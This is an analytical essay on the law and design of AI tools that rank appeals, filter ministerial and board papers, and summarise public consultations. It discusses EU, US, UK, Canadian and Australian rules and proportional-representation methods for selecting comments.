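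The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only a general outline and said that its customers, such as banks, took the decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

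Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that this conclusion depended on the referring German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU also wanted to close a loophole. It warned, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that people could get around Article 22 if a score were only a "preparatory act". The bank would then be the one taking the decision, but only the agency could explain the score.

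The judgment makes it much harder for an office to say that its tool takes no decisions, but doesn't settle the case of the appeals tool. Officers follow the ranking strictly when choosing which appeal to open next, but not when deciding whether the person should win, so a claimant would have to show that the delay alone is as serious as a legal effect. Six months without rent money may well be that serious, but an extra month's wait over a small sum probably isn't. People whose appeals officers never open have the strongest argument, because a low score denies them a hearing.

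If Article 22 did apply, claimants could request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the CJEU held that this means an understandable explanation of how someone's data affected the result, not just a formula. These rules may change, because the Commission's draft amendments to the GDPR would rewrite Article 22. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted in July that the proposals to amend the GDPR were still going through the EU's legislative process.

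### The United States, Britain and Canada

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, even if a human oversees it. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give affected people a way to appeal.

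The agency could argue that the principal basis for each decision is the officer's reading of the appeal. That is true of the appeals that an officer opens. No decision has been made on the unopened appeals, and leaving an appeal in a queue is hardly an "action" in the ordinary sense. A claimant could answer that choosing whom to hear first is an action and that the score is its only basis. The claimant's reading fits the purpose of the memorandum better, but each agency decides how to classify its own systems. The memorandum also does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance.

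In Britain, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of any tool that has a "significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect. This wording covers tools that only sort, which is why there are public records of DWP's two systems. But the standard is government policy rather than an act of Parliament, and it sets no minimum for accuracy or recall, so a department can comply by honestly describing a tool that works poorly.

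The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Its safeguards include the right to be told about a significant automated decision, to contest it and to have a person intervene. They apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. An officer who reads every appeal in full is meaningfully involved in deciding it, so the claimant would probably not have these rights. The claimant could argue that the ranking is a separate decision in which nobody was involved, but British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after the UK left the EU.

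The definitions in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making cover technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision makers, and official guidance includes systems that classify cases by risk or priority. A federal department would have to complete and publish an impact assessment of the appeals tool before using it. The assessment puts the tool at one of four levels, and higher levels require more outside review and human involvement.

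| Rules | Do they cover the appeals tool? | What they would require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly, from December 2027 if new | Testing, logs and human oversight |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Perhaps, if the delay is serious enough | Human review on request and an explanation |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Arguably, but only in federal agencies | Testing, monitoring and a route of appeal |
| UK transparency standard | Yes | A public record of the tool |
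| UK act of 2025 | Probably not, if officers read each appeal | Notice and a right to contest |
| Canadian directive | Yes, in federal departments | A published impact assessment |

The answers differ mainly because the requirements of the EU's AI Act and the Canadian directive depend on what a tool is for, while those of the data protection rules depend on who took a particular decision.

### Appeals that nobody opens

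People at the bottom of the list may do better to challenge the delay than the AI. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a hearing within a reasonable time in many disputes over benefits. In the United States, courts can order an agency to act if it has "unreasonably delayed", however it arranged its queue.

A court order to decide one claimant's appeal sooner may only move the delay to somebody else. In 1991, the drug company Barr asked a federal appeals court in Washington to make the Food and Drug Administration decide its applications, which were well past the legal deadline. The court agreed the agency was late but refused, because putting Barr first would move everyone else back one place. With 900 decisions a month for 1,000 appeals, an order in one claimant's favour would have the same effect. But the judges in Barr's case had no reason to think the agency had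 treated the company unfairly. A claimant who could show that the tool consistently ranked people with her condition too low would have a much better argument for moving up.

### The one who decides must hear

Other rules concern what the decision maker must consider, so they can apply even if the tool decides nothing. In a 1936 case about the prices livestock dealers could charge, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence first. Five years later, in the same dispute, it held that courts should not normally question an official about how he had considered the evidence, which made the duty hard to enforce. An AI filter's logs could make enforcement easier, because they might show that a document never reached the official.

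In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend*, an Australian case from 1986, a mining company had written to earlier ministers to correct an official report about where its uranium deposit lay. The department's summary for a new minister left out the correction, and the minister approved giving the land to an Aboriginal trust. The High Court held the approval invalid because the law required the minister to consider the harm to the company, using the latest information the department had. The same reasoning would apply if an AI system had written the summary.

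This protection covers only matters that the law obliges a minister to consider, which excludes most of an agenda. If a minister takes up only 20 of 40 deserving matters that carry no such duty, neither the minister nor the filter's operator breaks a rule.

Public consultations have stricter rules. A US agency that makes a regulation must consider and respond to "significant" comments, which courts have taken to mean comments that raise a relevant point and would require a change to the proposal if accepted. One person can make such a comment, so a count of how many people mentioned each theme is a poor guide to what the agency has to answer. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an air pollution plan because the agency had probably not properly answered commenters who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some of its 23 states dropped out. The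 dissenting justices doubted that anyone had raised the point clearly. A tool that filed those comments under "cost" would have made the agency more likely to leave the concern unanswered.

English courts require authorities to take the results of a consultation "conscientiously into account". This doesn't require a minister to read every response. But if an AI tool left out an important objection, and the objectors could prove it from the published responses, the decision would be open to challenge.

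### Company directors and board papers

Directors must also inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, held that directors had to consider "all material information reasonably available to them". It found directors grossly negligent for approving a sale after a 20-minute presentation. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that managers had received warnings about food safety but that the board had no system for hearing about them. A board that let an AI tool choose its papers without checking whether safety warnings reached it might face a similar claim.

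Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from experts chosen with reasonable care. It doesn't mention software. A director who reads an AI summary that the company secretary has checked and presented is probably protected, because an officer has vouched for it. Directors have a weaker claim to that protection if they put 400 pages of board papers into a chatbot and read only the answer.

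Having too much to read is a poor defence for directors who miss an error. In a 2011 Australian case, directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classified more than A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The judge held that they should have noticed the error themselves, and that a board can control how much information it receives. The ruling gives boards a reason to use AI to shorten their papers, but also makes them responsible for what they ask it to leave out.

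### Are the exemptions too narrow or too wide?

Critics of the AI Act disagree about whether it regulates too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. On this view, exemptions are essential, because an office shouldn't need a risk management system to detect duplicate attachments or send a letter to the right team. Heavy duties can also discourage useful tools. If the benefits agency gave up its ranking and decided appeals in order of arrival, after a year every new appeal would wait about six weeks, including one from someone with no money for food.

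In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the act, more than a hundred civil society groups objected that the exemption would let developers decide whether the main rules applied to their own products. A developer who misclassifies a tool can be fined, but a regulator first has to suspect a mistake. People the tool passed over are unlikely to report a mistake, because they may not know the tool exists. Since the 2026 regulation, the public register has also held less information that could prompt a regulator to check.

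The guidelines sensibly distinguish labelling from ranking, but a label can also determine who gets heard. If staff read letters marked "domestic abuse" on the day they arrive and those marked "change of address" a month later, the labels set the order as a ranking would. The tool might still seem to perform only a narrow procedural task, because the delay results from how the office uses the labels.

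A better test would be whether anyone reads the items a tool puts last. If somebody does within a few days, light duties are enough, whatever the tool is called. If nobody does, the tool is determining who gets heard, and it should meet the same standards as one that recommends decisions. This test would also cover tools that sort a minister's correspondence, which the AI Act's list leaves out. It would be harder to apply than a list of uses, because the answer can change whenever an office loses staff or receives more post.

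## What should such a system aim at, and how can it be built to do so?

Even a filter that meets every legal requirement needs a rule for what to put first. Suppose a housing minister has staked a career on a programme that insulates homes free of charge, and dislikes bad news about it. Tonight's red box has room for one more paper, and there are four candidates:

- a note about a town where the programme has cut heating bills by a third
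- an evaluation that finds the average home saves half the energy the minister promised
- a builder's objection that the law requires the minister to consider before renewing the contracts on Friday
- a summary of letters from 40 tenants whose walls have gone mouldy since workers insulated them

### Four targets and one place

A filter that predicts what the minister would open will pick the note about the town. One argument for this target is that ministers, unlike the filter's developers, answer to parliament and voters for their choices. The minister may also have a good reason for opening the note that isn't in the filter's data, such as a visit to the town tomorrow. And the office already has the records to train and test such a filter. But those records reflect the minister's dislikes as well as the minister's judgement, so the filter will probably delay the evaluation.

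On reflection, the minister might wish they had seen the evaluation. A parliamentary committee may be asking about the missing savings by November, and it would have been far better for the minister to hear about them from officials in March. Aiming at what the minister would want on reflection respects the minister's authority, but it requires better evidence than clicks. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by Jonathan Stray and colleagues at universities and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, reviews how recommender systems could serve people's values. It lists getting feedback from sources other than behaviour as an open problem.

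The minister could supply some of this feedback by rating a sample of shown and unshown papers about six months after they arrived, when it is clearer how things turned out. But hindsight can make any paper that predicted a disaster look essential, even if its evidence was weak. Some ministers would also honestly prefer not to have seen the evaluation, because then nobody could ask why they ignored it.

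If the target is the minister's legal mandate, the builder's objection comes first. The minister can't waive that mandate, and outsiders can check it against the law, but it is a narrow target. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, the uranium case, the court accepted that ministers can't read everything and may rely on a summary that omits insignificant facts. In 2024 the High Court of Australia heard the case of a minister who read only a summary and draft reasons before refusing to restore a visa. According to the legal note *does a decision maker need to read all relevant documents*, the minister was entitled to do this, even though the refusal in effect meant deportation.

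The number of people making a point may also matter little in law. Mondaq's *You really must properly read your government briefs* reports that when an Australian minister consulted on protecting wild rivers, 2,577 of the 3,602 submissions came through one campaign group's website. These were not all identical, but a judge found the differences insignificant. A filter built only around the legal mandate might therefore treat all 2,577 submissions as making a single point.

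The tenants have a claim to be heard because they live with the mould, and nobody between them and the minister gains by mentioning it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI for public deliberation needs a commitment to values such as equal voice, which may conflict with the preferences people show in their behaviour, such as for validation and avoiding conflict. The insulation minister has the same preferences. But almost everyone affected by a policy has some claim to be heard, so this target doesn't settle whether 40 tenants with mould should come before 40,000 taxpayers who are slightly overcharged.

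An office can't meet this target by asking a language model what tenants would probably say. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on US consultations about new regulations, compared the claims in model-written comments with those in real ones. It found that 60% of the models' claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's. Personal experience, which is most of what the tenants have to offer, made up only 0.8% of the models' claims.

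Of these targets, it makes sense to meet legal duties first, because they are few and a court can enforce them. What the minister would want on reflection is the best guide for filling most of the other places on the agenda. But people whom a programme harms shouldn't depend entirely on its sponsor's willingness to hear about the harm, so the system should reserve some places for them. What the minister tends to open is then useful mainly for breaking ties. The builder's objection should go in tonight because of Friday's deadline, and the evaluation and the tenants' letters should go in tomorrow.

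### Ten places for a thousand comments

Suppose 1,000 people comment on the insulation programme and the minister's briefing has room for ten themes. If 600 people back the same ten themes and the other 400 all back a different ten, choosing the themes with the most supporters gives every place to the larger group. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the same proportions to show how counting supporters can leave 40% of people unrepresented. A proportional rule would give six places to the larger group and four to the smaller one.

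Haris Aziz and colleagues defined a minimum standard, justified representation, in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014). If *n* people share *k* places on a list, every *n*/*k* people (here, 100) deserve one place. A list fails the standard if at least *n*/*k* people all approve the same item but none of them approves anything on the list.

Justified representation is weaker than proportionality. A list with nine themes from the 600 and one from the 400 would pass, because all 400 approve that one theme. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) sets out a stronger standard, proportional justified representation. If a group has at least *ℓ* × *n*/*k* members who all approve the same *ℓ* items, this standard requires the list to include at least *ℓ* items that are each approved by at least one member of the group.

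| Rule | Places for the 600 | Places for the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 10 | 0 |
| Justified representation | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Proportional justified representation | 6 | 4 |
| Themes from ten comments drawn at random | 6 on average | 4 on average |

A random draw is proportional on average, but it would give the 400 one place or none about 5% of the time. The two standards based on approval protect only people who agree with one another. If the 400 were eight groups of 50, each with its own themes, no group would reach 100, so neither standard would guarantee them anything.

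When tested on real opinions, justified representation has only slightly reduced the total number of approvals. Revel and colleagues took ten questions about campus protests that groups of about 300 Americans had answered, and selected eight comments on each question. Selecting the comments with the most approvals left 18% of participants with no comment they approved. Requiring justified representation reduced that share to 5%, and the selected comments still had about 95% as many approvals. One or two comments were always enough to meet the requirement, so at least six places remained for popular comments.

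*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared more rules on six of these questions. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most approved comments represented no more people than choosing comments at random. Both studies had to estimate most of the votes, since each participant had voted on only a few comments. A government office would have to estimate all of them, because people who write letters don't vote on each other's letters.

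Human selectors often fall short of the same standard. In a deliberative poll, members of the public discuss an issue in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator picks the few there is time for. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, audited 12 such panels and found that the moderators' choices failed justified representation in six. In the worst case, the moderator passed over a group more than twice the size needed to deserve a question.

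On 10 of the 12 panels, lists of questions written by GPT-4o were on average more representative than the moderator's. But on nine panels, a program that selected from participants' own questions did at least as well as the best of 100 AI-written lists, which is a good reason to show decision makers some questions in their original wording. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the moderators, though. De and colleagues inferred what each participant wanted from how closely a question resembled the participant's own, and the program was designed to do well on that measure. A moderator might also have dropped a popular question because nobody on the panel could answer it.

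### Generative social choice

Sometimes no single comment expresses what a group of people have in common. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed a method that has a language model write new statements and uses a voting rule to decide whom each one represents. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people:

1. The model writes a statement designed so that at least 20 people will feel well represented by it.
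2. From what each person has written, the model predicts how well the statement captures their view.
3. The method assigns the statement to the 20 people it fits best and sets them aside.
4. It repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

If the model did both of its tasks perfectly, the result would satisfy a version of justified representation in which each statement represents an equal share of the people. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called the method the only one so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. Real models make mistakes, so the guarantee needs testing.

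Fish and colleagues used the method to turn 100 US residents' views on abortion policy into five statements. They then surveyed 100 other residents and matched each to a statement. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is better evidence than the tests on old data because people judged the result themselves. But most Americans already have a view on abortion, and a few statements can cover most of those views, while complaints about insulation would probably be more varied.

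Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Larger groups get more words, because a summary could mislead its reader if it gave the same space to an opinion held by nine people in ten and the opposite opinion held by the tenth. With a limit of about 160 words, the system scored higher on average than four alternatives on three sets of drug reviews and a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One alternative was to ask GPT-4o for a proportional summary. The result is less convincing than that of the abortion survey, because some of the differences on one set of reviews could be due to chance and GPT-4o did both the writing and the scoring.

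### One letter about a boiler

Suppose one of the 1,000 comments says that the new insulation covers the boiler's flue and that the family keeps waking up with headaches. This could be carbon monoxide poisoning, and thousands of homes may have the same fault. But a group needs 100 people to deserve a place, and this comment comes from one person. Hafid and colleagues acknowledge that justified representation can leave out a very novel opinion that few people support. Generative social choice has the same problem, because it is designed to find statements that suit 100 people.

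Severe dangers therefore need a separate route, with no minimum number of supporters and no fixed number of places. A model could score each comment by how much harm would result if the writer were right. Staff would read every comment that scored above a low threshold, and an engineer would check the serious ones. If 50 of the 1,000 comments passed the threshold and one of them described a lethal fault, staff spending two minutes on each comment could find it in less than two hours.

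The model should not lower the score for the claim's lack of support, since the first person to report a fault usually has nobody to back them up. This will produce false alarms, and some people will learn to mention boilers to get attention. But that would only get their letters read, and the engineer's check would limit what anyone gained by exaggerating.

### What each safeguard corrects and costs

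| Safeguard | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Places reserved by type | Slow problems that always lose to urgent ones | Fewer places for other types |
| A place filled at random | Biases that nobody has noticed | Usually, one deserving matter |
| A visible list of what the filter left out | Leaders not knowing what to ask about | A few minutes per briefing |
| Links to the source text | Lost caveats and softened wording | Time to follow them |
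| Two independent summarisers | One model's way of organising the material | Staff time to compare them |
| A route around the filter | Matters that the filter keeps missing | Lobbying by people who know the route |
| Rules set by someone other than the vendor | Priorities that nobody in the office chose | Time and technical skill |

*Reserved places* suit slow problems, like the flood wall that will fail in ten years. In the office with 40 deserving matters a month and room for 20, a filter that puts immediate danger first could leave out all 12 slow problems every month. Reserving three places for them would prevent this. In a month with no good candidates, those places should go to other matters.

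*A random place* is harder to justify for a minister than for an auditor, because a matter drawn from everything the filter left out would rarely be a deserving one. The office could instead limit the draw to the 100 matters ranked just below the cut-off. If these included 15 of the 20 deserving matters that the filter left out, the office would draw a deserving one about every seven months. But it would never draw a matter that the filter had ranked near the bottom, where an unnoticed bias does most harm.

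*A list of what the filter left out* can be short. Reading 980 titles at five seconds each would take more than 80 minutes, but reading 30 subject headings with totals would take a few minutes. A minister who saw a line such as "Prisons: 20 received, 0 shown" would know to ask about it. The list should be in the briefing itself, since few of the legislators in Kalla and Porter's experiments opened a dashboard when sent a link to it.

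*Links from the source text* to the list or summary made from it could reveal omissions, which links back to the source do little to expose. De and colleagues added their tools to an online deliberation platform, where moderators can see how closely each participant's question resembles each one on the list, so a question that resembles none of them is easy to spot. A briefing tool could similarly highlight the passages in the original paper that its summary didn't use.

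Two summarisers should probably be different models rather than one model with two sets of instructions. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models each sort 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits, using five versions of the instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lists of themes from one model under different instructions overlapped by 0.13 on average, while those from different models overlapped by only 0.03. Some of this difference comes from wording, such as "food access" versus "nutrition access".

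The models classified comments as supporting or opposing the rule with 93% to 96% accuracy. But even after Najera and colleagues grouped similar labels, all four models gave the same main theme for only 1.4% of comments. An office that tested its tool only on support and opposition would not notice how rarely the themes matched. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, citing *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, points out that summaries can also change with the order in which a model receives the comments. Each model should therefore run more than once, with the comments shuffled.

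Disagreement between models can show staff where to read closely. When the models had to choose from 17 expert-written themes, they chose at least three different themes, or disagreed about whether the comment expressed support or opposition, for 266 of the 1,260 comments. Reading those 266 would take about nine hours, compared with 42 for the full set. However, Najera and colleagues warn that a fixed list of themes hides some disagreements without resolving them.

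People may also be less likely to copy AI when they see several different answers. In a smaller test, a human annotator labelled 40 comments, saw the models' labels and then changed 21 of the original labels. Nine of the new labels matched none of the first-round labels from the models or the annotator. This is weak evidence because the test had only one annotator.

*A route around the filter* works best if the people who can use it see problems first-hand. Colombia's Constitutional Court lets certain officials insist on a case that its selection chamber has excluded. The housing minister could similarly give the chief building inspector and a representative of front-line staff one place each on the agenda every month, which neither the filter nor the private office could refuse. Fixing the number of places would limit what lobbyists could gain by pressing these two people.

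*Rules set outside the vendor* would make the office's priorities explicit. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) designed a rule for selecting which arguments voters see before they vote in a poll. The rule uses only public records of who endorsed each argument and which arguments support or rebut others, so anyone can recheck a selection. Each voter, not the operator, controls how much weight the links between arguments receive. They argue that secret ranking is unacceptable in a binding vote however well it performs, just as people would reject an accurate vote count that nobody could audit.

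In about 17,000 simulated runs, this rule covered nearly as many of the available reasons as any method could have. Random selection covered about as many when every submission gave reasons, but the rule was better at putting varied reasons near the top and at handling submissions that gave none. The rule was still vulnerable to gaming. When a coalition flooded the poll with arguments that all made the same point, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34, and a version designed to resist flooding achieved only 0.44.

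Giving readers control of the settings is riskier when the reader is a minister who dislikes bad news. The insulation minister could set the system to show less criticism of the programme. One solution is for the minister to set the priorities for most places on the agenda, while an independent auditor, or somebody else the minister can't overrule, sets the minimum number of places for severe dangers and for people the programme affects.

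### Can a busy minister afford these safeguards?

One objection to safeguards is that each adds something to read, while a filter is supposed to save attention. The objection is strong against any measure that simply gives the minister more to read. Two full summaries would take twice as long to read as one, and multiple advocacy has the same drawback. It would be better for staff to compare the summaries and tell the minister only about differences that could change the decision.

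Reserved places and a route around the filter needn't make the agenda longer, because they can use some of the existing 20 places. They needn't make it worse either, because the filter already leaves out 20 deserving matters. If one of these, such as a slow problem, replaces a deserving matter on the agenda, the agenda still has 20 deserving matters. A random place, however, will usually replace a deserving matter with an undeserving one.

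Longer summaries may not represent people any better. Boehmer and colleagues also tested a version of their system that produced five statements of any length. Its summaries were two to three times as long as the word limit for the others, but scored lower on average on all four sets of comments. On one set, the difference could be due to chance.

Staff time is limited, so an office should drop safeguards that achieve nothing. If a minister hasn't asked about anything on the list of items the filter left out for a year, the list's headings may be too vague, or the filter may be leaving out little of importance. Staff can find out which by reading a sample of the omitted items before they drop the list.
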